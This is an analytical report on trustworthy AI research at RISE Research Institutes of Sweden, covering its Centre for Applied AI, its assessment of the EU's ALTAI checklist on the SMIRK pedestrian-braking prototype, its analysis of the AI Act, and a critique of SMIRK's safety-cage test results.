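# Trustworthy AI research at RISE Research Institutes of Sweden and its Centre for Applied AI

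## What RISE is and how its AI research is organised

RISE Research Institutes of Sweden is a research institute for industry and the public sector. It is a limited company wholly owned by the Swedish state, with its registered office in Gothenburg. It employs about 3,300 people across Sweden and in several subsidiaries abroad. It does applied research, often on commission from a company or a public authority, and also tests and certifies products, calibrates instruments and runs training courses. Artificial intelligence is one of many subjects at RISE, which also runs fire laboratories, tests protective equipment for hospitals and develops new uses for cellulose.

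The Swedish parliament has given RISE a social mission, which RISE's *Mission and governance* describes as strengthening the competitiveness of Swedish industry and helping the public sector deal with problems in society. The company has to make money but pays no dividend. In 2025 it received a state grant of SEK 880 million and used SEK 536 million of it to build expertise in line with its strategy.

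The grant is the smaller part of RISE's income. In 2020 RISE had revenue of about SEK 3.4 billion. According to its annual report, *Års- och hållbarhetsredovisning 2020*, 48 percent came from businesses, 26 percent from public research funders, 21 percent from state funds and 5 percent from the EU. So a research topic at RISE, including trustworthy AI, usually needs a paying customer or a successful grant application.

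### The EU's seven requirements

"Trustworthy AI" has an official European meaning. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI-HLEG), and in 2019 they published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In their definition, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. They then spelled out seven requirements for an AI system:

- Human agency and oversight: the system leaves people able to make their own informed decisions, and someone can supervise it and step in.
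- Technical robustness and safety: it works accurately and reliably, withstands attacks and has a fallback when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: it protects personal data, and its owners control the quality of the data and who may see them.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand how it reached a result, and they know that they are dealing with an AI system.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people whatever their age, gender or abilities.
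- Societal and environmental well-being: its developers take account of its effects on society, democracy and the environment.
- Accountability: auditors can examine it, somebody answers for the outcome, and people it harms can seek redress.

The guidelines are voluntary, unlike the AI Act, the later EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. RISE has internal AI rules and has tried the experts' self-assessment checklist, ALTAI, but the list of seven requirements is enough for sorting its research groups.

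### The Centre for Applied AI

AI research at RISE predates the present company, and much of it comes from SICS, the Swedish Institute of Computer Science. SICS belonged to the Swedish ICT group, which merged with the institutes Innventia and SP to form the present company. SICS then took the name RISE SICS, as ERCIM News announced in *SICS becomes RISE SICS*. AI Sweden (2020) dates SICS's entry into RISE to 2018, when Daniel Gillblad, a longtime SICS researcher, became RISE's head of research for AI. Gillblad left for AI Sweden at the end of 2020. AI Sweden, which calls itself the national centre for applied AI, is easy to confuse with RISE's Centre but is a separate organisation. It reports more than 170 partners in business, government and universities (AI Sweden, 2026).

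The Centre grew out of smaller programmes. RISE already had a long-term research platform called the Data Science Centre, and around 2019 it picked "Applied AI" as one of five areas to strengthen over three years. In 2020 it decided to turn that area into a "RISE Centre", its name for a larger and longer commitment. According to RISE's research strategy (RISE, 2020), a three-year area typically had SEK 8–10 million a year. A RISE Centre runs for seven years on about SEK 50 million a year, with SEK 12 million from the state grant and at least SEK 12 million from private sources. These are the standard terms for any RISE Centre, and the AI Centre's actual budget may differ. If the seven-year term applies and began in 2020, it ends in 2027.

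In the annual report for 2020, Pia Sandvik, then RISE's chief executive, said that the institute was still setting up the Centre in early 2021.

Sverker Janson, director of the Centre for Applied AI, explained in RISE's *Mobilisation for applied AI* why the institute needed a centre. RISE already had experts in AI, law, ethics and particular industries, but customers reached the right one more or less by luck, for instance because their contact at RISE happened to know that person. Janson wanted a "one-stop shop". If a customer's AI project ran into an ethical problem, one of the institute's digital ethics experts would come to the next meeting. The Centre connects specialists who belong to other parts of RISE, including those in ethics.

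As of August 2026 the Centre had 50 AI researchers, according to RISE's *About the Center*. It also manages a network of more than 70 "AI ambassadors" in different fields and a wider network of over 500 researchers. The Centre's own researchers therefore make up under 2 percent of RISE's staff, and the wider network about 15 percent. Besides running its own research programme, the Centre supplies experts to projects elsewhere in RISE, offers test facilities and computing infrastructure, and advises companies, public bodies and research funders. It also runs the AI Agenda for Sweden, a network of public authorities, companies, universities and civil society groups. The network drew up a 25-point plan for the use of AI in Sweden and presented it to the parliament and government.

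I'd be careful with the headcounts.

The figures of 50, 70 and 500 already appeared in *The State of AI by RISE*, RISE's magazine reviewing 2020–2024, so nobody seems to have updated them for some time. The magazine also reports 150 AI projects. OECD's *Research Institutes of Sweden (Rise)* (2025) reports more than 60 active AI researchers and more than 75 projects. Neither source defines an AI researcher or an AI project, which probably explains much of the difference. The figures give a rough idea of size but are not a reliable measure of growth.

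RISE's *Sverker Janson* describes Janson as both director of the Centre and manager of the Computer Systems unit, which works on AI platforms, machine learning algorithms and compilers. He was still the Centre's contact in August 2026. The institute's general page on AI, RISE's *Applied and responsible AI for industry and society*, lists a different contact, Stella Riad, as acting department head. The department is Industrial Systems, according to the profile in RISE's *Stella Riad*, and Riad is also active in the Centre. AI researchers at RISE work in several departments, including Computer Science, which has around 100 experts in AI, cybersecurity and related fields.

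### What the Centre says it studies

The Centre divides its work into four strands: applied AI, AI research, AI transformation (helping organisations adopt the technology) and AI policy. RISE's *Science of AI* sets out six focus areas for the research strand. Deep learning covers the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI, with attention to privacy, efficiency and sustainability. Natural language processing includes finding cheaper ways to run large language models and using them to find side effects of medicines. Computer vision deals with images from cameras, satellites and other sensors. Advanced data analytics uses causal reasoning and Bayesian statistics to detect and diagnose anomalies, for example in telecom networks. AI platforms and edge covers infrastructure, from cloud servers to small embedded devices. AI for science applies machine learning to physics simulations,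 materials and chemistry.

RISE's *Areas of expertise* gives a longer list of eleven areas. Deep learning, language and vision appear again, and the other eight are more specialised: chemistry and toxicology, batteries, driver modelling, industrial AI, the engineering of AI systems in daily operation, machine learning as a fast substitute for slow simulations, privacy-preserving machine learning, and federated learning.

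Only two entries in the two lists directly match any of the seven requirements, and both match privacy and data governance. Neither list has a group for explainability, robustness, fairness or verification. The privacy-preserving group studies what a trained system retains from its training data and looks for methods that can provide guarantees about it. The other entry, federated learning, trains a shared model across many devices or organisations without gathering their raw data in one place.

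RISE's *Center for Applied AI* comes closer to the experts' vocabulary in describing the policy strand, where it mentions transparency, fairness, accountability and data security. But that strand develops guidelines, policies and standards, which is different from testing whether a particular model is fair.

RISE does research on at least some of the missing topics, but under other names. The magazine gives two examples. Language researchers working with the Swedish Medical Products Agency study explainability as part of a drug safety project, and the cybersecurity researchers try to make AI systems more robust against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model. A list of groups shows how an institute divides itself up and what it wants customers to notice, but not how much a group publishes or whether the research is any good.

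The magazine should be read with some caution. RISE produced it with help from ChatGPT and published its instructions to the chatbot, one of which was to "Show ethical standpoints and ensure a positive conclusion". RISE also reports that about half of the "facts" ChatGPT supplied were wrong, and that people finished the text.

### Where the other trustworthy AI work sits

Among RISE's units, the Data Analysis unit in Computer Science most clearly names trustworthy AI as part of its work. Its job advertisement *Researcher AI/ML and Data science*, with a deadline in December 2025, lists three areas of work: AI for industry, AI for science, and "Trustworthy AI (explainability, ethics, and compliance)". Martin Körling headed the unit at the time. The listed qualifications are deep learning, Bayesian inference, programming and experience of writing grant applications. They don't include a background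 in explainability or ethics, so trustworthy AI may be a smaller part of the job than its place among the three areas suggests.

In *Data science*, RISE also offers to evaluate and develop explainable algorithms for important decisions in insurance, health care and the public sector.

Industrial Systems, Riad's department, also does explainability research. Mochaourab leads a research area there, and his listed subjects include explainable AI, data privacy, game theory and computer vision. The department is part of the Digital Systems division and was still recruiting in February 2026, as RISE's *Research Project Manager in Human-System Interaction* (2026) shows. RISE and the supercomputing organisation NAISS jointly lead the consortium behind Sweden AI Factory. According to RISE's *Sweden AI Factory and NVIDIA Collaborate to Shape the Future*, the factory gives start-ups, smaller companies,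 universities and public bodies free supercomputer time and expert help.

RISE also does safety research in its work on vehicles. It has had a unit for this called Humanized Autonomy, and it owns AstaZero, a proving ground for automated vehicles outside Borås. The 2020 strategy also describes a long-term research platform for validating autonomous driving. According to the strategy, RISE needed the platform because established methods of technical evaluation were inadequate for questions about AI, cybersecurity and communication. The vehicle work includes SMIRK, a prototype that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. The Centre's two lists have no separate heading for any of this work, and the closest entry is driver modelling.

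RISE's project *Trustworthy AI for Digitalized Industries* aims to help manufacturers move towards "Industry 5.0", meaning industry that is human-centred, resilient and sustainable as well as digital. Its members build applied AI, analyse how the technology affects the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and study its social and ethical side so that systems comply with AI regulation. The project is active and has twelve members, and RISE coordinates it.

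Its duration is "tillsvidare", Swedish for "until further notice", so it looks more like a standing research group than a fixed-term project. The description includes no budget, milestones or results to judge it by. The aims cover the seven requirements unevenly. They include regulation, ethics and sustainability, as well as resilience, which is close to robustness, but the description omits fairness and how a system would be tested before a factory relied on it.

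## How RISE defines trustworthy AI, and its trial of the EU checklist

People at RISE use "trustworthy AI" in more than one sense. The institute's rules for its own staff follow the AI Act and the EU experts' guidelines. Cristofer Englund, as head of the Humanized Autonomy unit, described trustworthy AI as getting users to rely on the technology. Sverker Janson writes about it mostly in terms of infrastructure and resilience. In 2021, researchers from Humanized Autonomy applied ALTAI, the EU experts' checklist, to a braking system and had to decide what each requirement meant for that product.

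### The rules for RISE's own staff

RISE has guidelines for everyone who procures, develops, modifies or uses AI on its behalf, and separate ones for chatbots and language models. It describes the AI Act as central to its work on responsible AI. It works with the Act's ranking of AI uses by risk, the roles the Act gives organisations along the supply chain, and "seven risk areas" from the EU's guidelines.

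Those risk areas are evidently the AI-HLEG's seven requirements. The new name makes them sound weaker, because an organisation can examine a risk, decide that the benefits outweigh it and go ahead, whereas a system has to meet a requirement. RISE does describe its assessments as weighing benefits against risks, though it says this must never be at the expense of health, the environment or human rights.

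RISE's firmest rule is that a human being is always responsible for the use of an AI system and for the outcome, and that nobody can delegate this responsibility to AI. This is narrower than the AI-HLEG's definition of accountability, which also includes audits and redress. RISE does offer people who encounter an AI system a way to report risks or harm. Under transparency, it mentions labelling AI-generated images but does not mention explaining how a system reached a decision.

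The rules are looser for research. The AI Act exempts scientific research from some of its provisions. RISE accepts untested prototypes in controlled environments but requires more security and robustness before a real-world trial. RISE gives no example of a project that it changed or stopped because of the rules, so there is little evidence of how it applies its policy in practice.

### Trust and trustworthiness

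In RISE's *Trustworthy AI*, Englund starts from the user's point of view, imagining a car that brakes suddenly at 70 mph for no apparent reason. The driver will probably distrust it from then on. If the car reports that it is braking because of ice, the driver is more likely to let it do more of the driving. He adds that explanations must suit the listener, since a lawyer and a layperson need different accounts of a legal decision, and the same driver may be curious one day and impatient the next. He also wants systems to recognise their own limits, so that a car that learned to drive on dry summer roads warns the driver when it starts to rain.

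The AI-HLEG's definition, as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises it, has no such starting point. The terms "lawful", "ethical" and "robust" describe a system and how people use it, whereas trust is an attitude. People can trust a system that lacks these properties or distrust one that has them, just as a driver can trust a car with bad brakes.

Englund's article conflates them. It presents trustworthy AI as "all about" users' confidence, but the message about ice would reassure the driver just as well if the road were dry. An explanation makes a system more trustworthy only if it is accurate or helps someone catch a mistake. The warning about rain is different, because engineers can test whether a system recognises unfamiliar conditions. The confusion extends beyond RISE. Reinhardt (2022) observed in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* that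 almost everyone in the field agreed AI should be trustworthy, but that it was much less clear what "trust" and "trustworthiness" meant.

### Janson on resilience and infrastructure

Janson's essays cover more than individual AI systems. In 2025, after an internal workshop on future scenarios, Janson called for AI that keeps working through disruptions, reflects shared values and doesn't depend on short-term commercial interests. In one of the workshop's scenarios, Europe in 2035 has control of its digital infrastructure, based on open source, transparency and common regulation. Janson contrasted this with the Swedish Tax Agency's recent decision to adopt Microsoft 365, as an example of the public sector's reliance on non-European cloud services.

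By 2026 the emphasis had moved to AI in daily operation, where organisations need robust and reproducible results. Janson argued that the choice of foundation model, the large general-purpose model underneath an application, now rarely makes much difference. The capacity to train and run AI matters more, along with control over data, costs and dependencies.

The seven requirements don't cover this well. A hospital's AI system could meet all of them and still depend on a foreign cloud provider that the hospital can't influence. Conversely, a system that runs on Swedish servers could still discriminate against patients. Janson's essays are short opinion pieces and offer no way to measure resilience. Independence from commercial interests would be hard for RISE itself, which got almost half its income from businesses in 2020.

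### How the ALTAI trial worked

The AI-HLEG presented ALTAI on 17 July 2020. More than 350 stakeholders had helped pilot an earlier version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). Developers answer questions about their own system under each of the seven requirements. The web version then charts how well the system does on each and makes recommendations. The Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* warns that the results rest on the organisation's own assessment and serve only to identify areas for improvement.

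In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied the checklist to SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking prototype, during its development. They wanted to know how much of ALTAI applies to driver-assistance systems and what SMIRK would need to comply.

The eight authors worked in three rounds. Two from Lund University read the checklist and SMIRK's documentation and drafted an assessment. Markus Borg and Joshua Bronson of RISE then revised it with them and added an explicit ethical perspective. Finally, four from the Gothenburg company Infotiv reviewed it from an industrial perspective, and the team treated the result as validated. All eight had taken part in SMIRK workshops, so nobody independent of the project checked the answers. The Insight Centre's instructions suggest that legal officers, managers and front-line staff might help complete ALTAI,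 but the team's stated expertise was in engineering, testing, industrial economics and ethics.

SMIRK had no commercial manufacturer, so the authors invented one. "Company X" is a Tier 1 supplier, meaning a firm that sells complete subsystems directly to car manufacturers. The authors expected manufacturers to start requiring assessments like ALTAI from such suppliers. They also gave SMIRK a roadmap of four versions:

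- SMIRK-MVP works on a straight road in perfect conditions with a single pedestrian. Its model learns only from synthetic images.
- SMIRK-Local handles hills, curves, weather and several pedestrians. It learns from synthetic and real data and needs no network connection.
- SMIRK-Remote uploads data from the car every night, and Company X uses them to train better models and update the fleet.
- SMIRK-Federated retrains its model in each car every night and shares the updates with other cars through federated learning.

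Much of the assessment therefore describes what an imaginary company would do with products that existed only as plans.

### What the authors kept and what they dropped

Under human agency and oversight, Borg and colleagues dropped the questions about direct interaction between a person and an AI system, including those about unhealthy attachment to it. They kept the questions on over-reliance, unwanted interference and human oversight. To prevent over-reliance, they suggested a dashboard light that shows when SMIRK is ready to intervene, but left the decision to the car manufacturer. Nobody can abort one of SMIRK's split-second decisions, so trained developers provide oversight by supervising the design and monitoring the system.

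How well they could do this depends on the version. SMIRK-Remote and SMIRK-Federated store images and radar data and send information to the company, so engineers can study a strange incident afterwards. SMIRK-Local, the first major release, sends nothing, but it raises fewer privacy problems because it doesn't continuously collect pictures of people in the street. Better oversight here means some loss of privacy, which a team can easily miss when it answers the two sets of questions separately.

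They kept every question on technical robustness and safety and answered most of them with industry standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety in cars, ISO 21448 complements it for systems that rely on machine learning, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Company X would also have a third party verify the system and run statistical tests on every retrained model, because new training images can make a model worse at things it used to do well.

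All the questions on privacy and data governance stayed too, although SMIRK-MVP has no privacy concerns because its training images are synthetic. For the other versions, Company X would encrypt data, anonymise faces, log who opened the dataset and why, and appoint a data protection officer. If someone asked the company to erase their data, it would remove that data from the dataset. The assessment cites a European Parliament research report for the view that the company could keep a model already trained on the data, because the model no longer contains personal data. That is doubtful, because model inversion attacks, which the same assessment wants auditors to check for, reconstruct training data from a finished model. RISE's own privacy researchers also study what trained systems retain.

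On transparency, they kept traceability and explainability and dropped communication with users. SMIRK would log each decision with its camera image and radar signal, so that Company X could reproduce the output and find the training data behind it. The company would explain a decision when the car manufacturer asked. Englund wanted the car to give the driver an explanation immediately. The study also calls it important that drivers learn why the car has braked, but it leaves teaching them to the manufacturer.

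The fairness questions on bias and on involving affected groups were kept, but those on accessibility were dropped because the manufacturer designs the controls and displays.

They judged the whole requirement on societal and environmental well-being not applicable. They argued that a driver-assistance system affects society only marginally and indirectly, and that matters such as truck drivers' jobs belong to the debate about self-driving vehicles. This is reasonable for jobs but less convincing for the environment. SMIRK-Federated would retrain a neural network in every car every night, and Company X could estimate the electricity this would use. RISE's own rules aim for as little negative climate impact as possible.

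Under accountability, they dropped only the question on redress, reasoning that the driver remains ultimately responsible. This is probably the hardest of their omissions to defend, because their own hazard analysis found that the main danger was braking for pedestrians who aren't there, which could cause a rear-end collision. Neither SMIRK's driver nor the people in the car behind would have had any say in the braking.

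### Question 5.5: what is fairness?

In question 5.5 of ALTAI, the AI-HLEG asks for an explicit definition of fairness but proposes none, so developers have to write their own. Borg and colleagues call this a major issue. They model their definition on safety, which safety engineers define as the absence of unacceptable risk. Company X therefore defines fairness as the "absence of unwanted bias" that systematically favours privileged groups and disadvantages unprivileged ones.

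Suppose, to take invented numbers, that SMIRK missed 2 percent of adults and 5 percent of children. A developer might attribute the gap to optics rather than bias, because children are smaller and harder to detect. A parent might reply that the cause makes no difference to the child. The definition can't settle this because it has no criterion for which bias is "unwanted". To apply it, Company X would need a list of groups, a measure of error and a limit on how much that error may differ between groups.

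The paper provides some of this. It takes a checklist of groups from the safety standard UL 4600, and describes plans to test for bias with IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit and consult advocates for elderly people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children. But it sets no limit and doesn't choose a measure. The analogy with safety fails here because ISO 26262 includes a method for grading risk by severity, exposure and how well the driver can control the situation, while the paper's fairness definition has no equivalent.

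The paper's data plan has a similar weakness. Company X would collect images that match the make-up of the EU population, so wheelchair users would appear in only a small share of the pictures, and the model could still miss them more often than other people. Anonymising faces may help fairness by hiding protected characteristics, as the paper argues, but it also removes information that a tester could use to compare groups.

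### Would certification be enough?

Borg and colleagues recommend three changes to ALTAI. They want separate versions for the concept, development and operation of a system, with support for repeated assessments, because the current list often reads as if the product were already finished. They want task forces of ethicists and engineers to adapt the list to fields such as medicine, finance and cars, much as the general safety standard IEC 61508 led to specialised standards. Finally, they want to restructure the list by splitting the overloaded section on robustness and safety and moving overlapping accountability questions to the sections that already cover them.

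They conclude more boldly about compliance: "Appropriate safety and security certification would be sufficient for ALTAI." This sentence follows a remark about technical robustness and safety, so they may have meant only that requirement. Read more broadly, it conflicts with their assessment that Company X also needs fairness training, consultation with advocacy groups and rules for personal data. Elsewhere they write that safety and security standards go "a long way" but must be combined with good machine-learning practice.

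Even the narrower claim is untested. Company X's certificates are fictional, and no certifier examined SMIRK for this study. The researchers assessed a prototype from their own project and answered the checklist on behalf of a fictional company that could adopt any safeguard without paying for it. A real supplier might find some of the measures too expensive, or fail an audit. The exercise is better evidence about ALTAI, where the researchers found gaps and duplication, than about SMIRK's trustworthiness.

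The study's stated reason for setting aside the broadest ethical questions is that a supplier of one component can't settle the social effects of automated driving alone and should keep its assessment within its own context. That is fair, but questions that don't apply to the supplier can still apply to the system. The study leaves accessibility, dashboard design and communication with drivers to a car manufacturer that took no part in it, so those questions go unanswered unless the manufacturer does its own assessment.

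### RISE's analysis of the AI Act

Unlike ALTAI, the AI Act is binding. Two RISE researchers, legal expert Susanne Stenberg and Håkan Burden, who studies AI and IT systems, have followed it since it was a proposal. RISE's *Regulating Trust* (2022) introduces their position paper on how far the Act would build trust in AI. The position paper is based on a draft from the Council, which represents the member states.

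In RISE's *Take the opportunity to influence the AI Act* (2023), Burden explained that European technical standards would describe what counts as representative data and sufficient robustness. Legislators left some of the hardest definitions to others, as the AI-HLEG did with fairness, but under the Act standards bodies write them rather than individual developers. Burden and Stenberg urged more companies to take part in the standards work. In RISE's *Are your AI systems ready for Europe's new AI regulation*, Burden also pointed out that a manufacturer can't avoid the Act by declining to call its product AI, because the legal definition determines whether the Act applies.

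Burden's view of trust differs from Englund's. In RISE's *Regulation of AI*, he says that people buy a toaster without knowing how it works, and that the EU wants to achieve the same for AI through product safety. Buyers then rely on the rules behind the product rather than on an explanation of how it works. This keeps trust closer to trustworthiness if the standards are good and enforced. The rules barely affect a system that guides shoppers to the right aisle, but a system that decides where to send ambulances first must have a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

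Of the three RISE researchers in that article, Janson worried that a new company might not be able to spend half a million on certification, while Burden and Stenberg didn't see the extra cost as a problem for society. Burden suggested that a company unwilling to manage its own quality perhaps shouldn't be grading students. RISE has an interest here because it offers companies help with the Act and takes part in most of the EU's new AI test facilities.

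For their most concrete analysis, Burden and Stenberg worked with Måns Olsson of Lund University to examine whether public transport operators could reuse surveillance footage to count passengers. They concluded that the proposed Act would make it easier to obtain personal data for training the counting system, but that operators would still have to follow data protection law when using the system, according to RISE's *How the new AI regulations will affect business models in public transport* (2023). Burden and Stenberg also wrote an appendix on the Act for a report by four Swedish public agencies on shared AI services (RISE, 2023).

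RISE later led a one-year project on how market surveillance authorities view AI and its oversight, with SEK 1 million from the innovation agency Vinnova. The project ended in June 2025 and only partly met its goals, according to Vinnova's *Capacity enhancement for more efficient AI regulation*. That autumn, a Swedish report proposed dividing supervision among several authorities, with the Post and Telecom Authority in the lead. Stenberg notes in RISE's *The AI Act is changing the landscape of artificial intelligence* that many of the affected industries have never dealt with such an authority.

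The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its transparency duties since August 2026, according to the compliance news service GRIP. A provisional agreement of 7 May 2026 delays some requirements for high-risk AI systems, according to Last Mile Solutions' *AI governance in e-mobility*.

The Act would apply less directly to a system like SMIRK. Bird & Bird's *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that vehicles have their own approval legislation, and that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds rules on AI safety components to that legislation. A real Company X would probably face those requirements when its customer applied for approval of the car.

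## Safety and robustness: the SMIRK emergency-braking tests

SMIRK came out of SMILE, a series of three projects that began in 2016 and brought RISE together with Volvo, Volvo Cars and several Swedish engineering firms. Industry and public funders each paid half. In the first two projects, researchers studied why established safety methods don't fit machine learning and what could replace them. In the third, they built SMIRK and a safety case for its pedestrian recognition. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

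### Why trained models don't fit older standards

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car software, engineers review the source code and run tests that execute all of it. They can review little of a neural network this way, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training, sometimes hundreds of millions of them, and not from rules an engineer wrote for recognising a pedestrian.

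Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) concluded that closing this gap would probably require new standards rather than amendments to old ones. *Safely Entering the Deep* reviewed 64 papers and drew on six workshops with the Swedish car industry and a survey of 49 practitioners in safety-critical fields, only 10 of whom thought their organisation was well prepared. Academic papers mostly proposed mathematical proofs, control theory or statistics, while the practitioners considered simulated tests the most promising. None of the practitioners claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the survey is more reliable as a record of industry's preferences than as evidence that those methods work.

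The workshops also favoured a "safety cage", a supervising component that checks each input and hands over to a simpler system without machine learning if the input looks unlike the training data. A safety cage therefore needs a reliable way to flag unfamiliar input, known as out-of-distribution detection. According to the review, the technology was ready.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, give reason for doubt. They trained four networks on a standard collection of small photographs and tested them on other photographs, pictures of house numbers and random noise. Three detection methods gave every image an anomaly score. In the simplest, the score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the highest probability the network assigns to any category. They measured how well the scores separated familiar from unfamiliar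 images, on a scale where 50 percent is no better than guessing and 100 percent is perfect.

More accurate networks generally did better on the unfamiliar photographs. But versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point could differ in detection by up to 10 percent, or 20 percent on house numbers. One network scored below 6 percent on random noise with two of the methods, so those methods rated noise as more familiar than real photographs. Anyone who retrains a network would therefore have to test its safety cage again, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

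These were not road scenes. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) later took the question to driving data.

### How SMIRK works

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe the finished prototype, which runs in a commercial driving simulator called ESI Pro-SiVIC. They kept its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work, very small. The car drives on a rural road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. SMIRK then works in five steps:

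1. The radar tracks an object ahead, and SMIRK calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, SMIRK checks the latest camera image.
2. YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection network, draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian and gives it a confidence score. SMIRK ignores scores below 0.448.
3. An autoencoder checks what is in the box. This is a second network, which compresses the picture to about 3 percent of its size and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. If the mean squared difference between the original and the copy is above 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object.
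4. A set of simple rules catches absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the object passes every check, SMIRK brakes at full power.

Steps 3 and 4 are the safety cage. Unlike the cage discussed in the workshops, it has no backup system to take over. When SMIRK rejects an object, it doesn't brake, and the driver has to react. SMIRK also keeps rejecting that object, whatever later images show. The cage therefore guards against needless braking, but if it wrongly rejects a pedestrian, SMIRK won't brake for that person.

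### From 34 items to a safety case

The team built its argument with AMLAS, a University of York method described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021). Its six stages are defining the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce documents, data or test results and fill in a template that connects them to a safety claim. Of the 34 items in total, 12 are the templates and completed arguments, and the other 22 include the requirements, datasets, model and test reports.

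One branch of SMIRK's safety argument starts from the rule that the car must brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. The team's hazard analysis found two ways to break this rule: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else, known as "ghost braking". Both can kill, but a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK has missed and cannot counteract ghost braking. The team therefore required SMIRK to reject objects unlike its training data and set a limit on false detections. The evidence that SMIRK stays within this limit consists of the test images, the results and the record of how the team tested the model. An assessor can check each step of the argument and challenge a specific one.

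The argument holds only if the safety requirements given to the component are correct. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it without other standards. The title *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* therefore overstates the safety case, which covers only pedestrian recognition in a simulator. The team evaluated the case through workshops and journal peer review, but a certification body would require more.

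### What the safety cage achieved

The team allowed at most 0.1 percent false positives per image within 80 metres. They counted a box as a false positive if it overlapped a pedestrian's true position by less than half. This includes both a box around a cone that the network labels as a person and a badly drawn box around a real pedestrian.

The developers' internal test data had 105,588 images in this range, so the limit was about 105 false positives. The network alone produced 444 (0.42 percent), about four times the limit. Adding the safety cage reduced the number to 13 (0.012 percent). Engineers from Infotiv, who had no part in developing the model, then ran the same test on separate verification data with new figures and objects. In those 158,066 images, the cage cut the false positives from 330 to 23.

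| | Limit | Internal data, network alone | Internal data, with cage | Verification data, network alone | Verification data, with cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

These rates understate the network's problem with false positives because they are calculated over all images, about 97 percent of which show a pedestrian. Subtracting the pedestrian scenarios from the internal data leaves 1,000 images of cones and spheres, on which the network produced 688 false positives. It produced 456 on 1,000 verification images of cubes and pyramids. The cage removed all of them, so SMIRK clearly needs it.

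The cage also made SMIRK miss more people. The effect was small on the internal data, where the cage removed 431 false positives within 80 metres and lost only 20 correct detections. On the verification data, it removed 307 false positives but lost 2,762 correct detections, all of pedestrians within 50 metres. The miss rate at that range rose nearly 18-fold, from 0.18 to 3.2 percent. This is still under the 7 percent limit, but the internal tests had not indicated any such rise.

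Another requirement concerns repeated misses, for which Borg and colleagues give two different limits. In the list of requirements, they allow SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences, but in the results they apply a limit of 3 percent. SMIRK scored 2.3 percent with the cage, which meets only the looser limit. One of the two limits may be a mistake.

### The road worker

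With the safety cage, misses on the verification data rose from 54 to 2,600 for male figures but only from 74 to 87 for female ones. Borg and colleagues don't discuss this gap, and neither the fairness question nor the calculation below comes from their paper.

The tests don't show that SMIRK is biased against men. The verification data had only one male figure, a road worker, along with one woman in business clothes and one child. The developers had trained the model on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the worker's clothing may have been unfamiliar to the autoencoder. The internal data support this explanation, because the man there wore business-casual clothes and the cage raised misses by similar amounts for both adults, from 99 to 109 for him and from 91 to 102 for the woman. But with only one figure of each kind, nobody can properly separate the effects of clothing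 and gender.

The miss rate for the road worker alone probably exceeds the 7 percent limit. Each figure went through the same 616 scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the 92,028 close-range images, or roughly 30,700. The cage added 2,546 misses for him, all within 50 metres, which is about 8.3 percent of those images. SMIRK passes because the limit applies to all pedestrians together. But the team also required it to recognise pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance, and this result casts doubt on whether it does.

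The team looked closely at children, whom it considered the most troublesome group, and found that SMIRK met the limits for them. It had also balanced the dataset by age and gender, guided by Swedish accident statistics. Neither step would reveal a problem with work clothes, which matters because road workers spend more time near traffic than most people.

### Braking in the simulator

Good results on single images don't guarantee that a car will brake in time, so the team also tested the complete system. Combining different positions, speeds, directions and figures gave 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios. The team chose 25 that together covered every pair of conditions.

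SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 tests and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), and SMIRK barely reduced the speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. Both count as passes because the criterion was whether SMIRK started braking.

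In 13 more scenarios the object was a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid, and SMIRK never braked. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10 percent in the numerical settings, and SMIRK passed again. The slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, within the required limit of 100.

Still, there were few tests. The scenarios with other objects add up to 26 runs without ghost braking. Even if these were independent random samples, which they weren't, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11 percent at 95 percent confidence. The road worker appeared in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time. This is reassuring, but four scenarios can't rule out a fault that affects about one close-range image in twelve.

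### How far the results carry over to real cars

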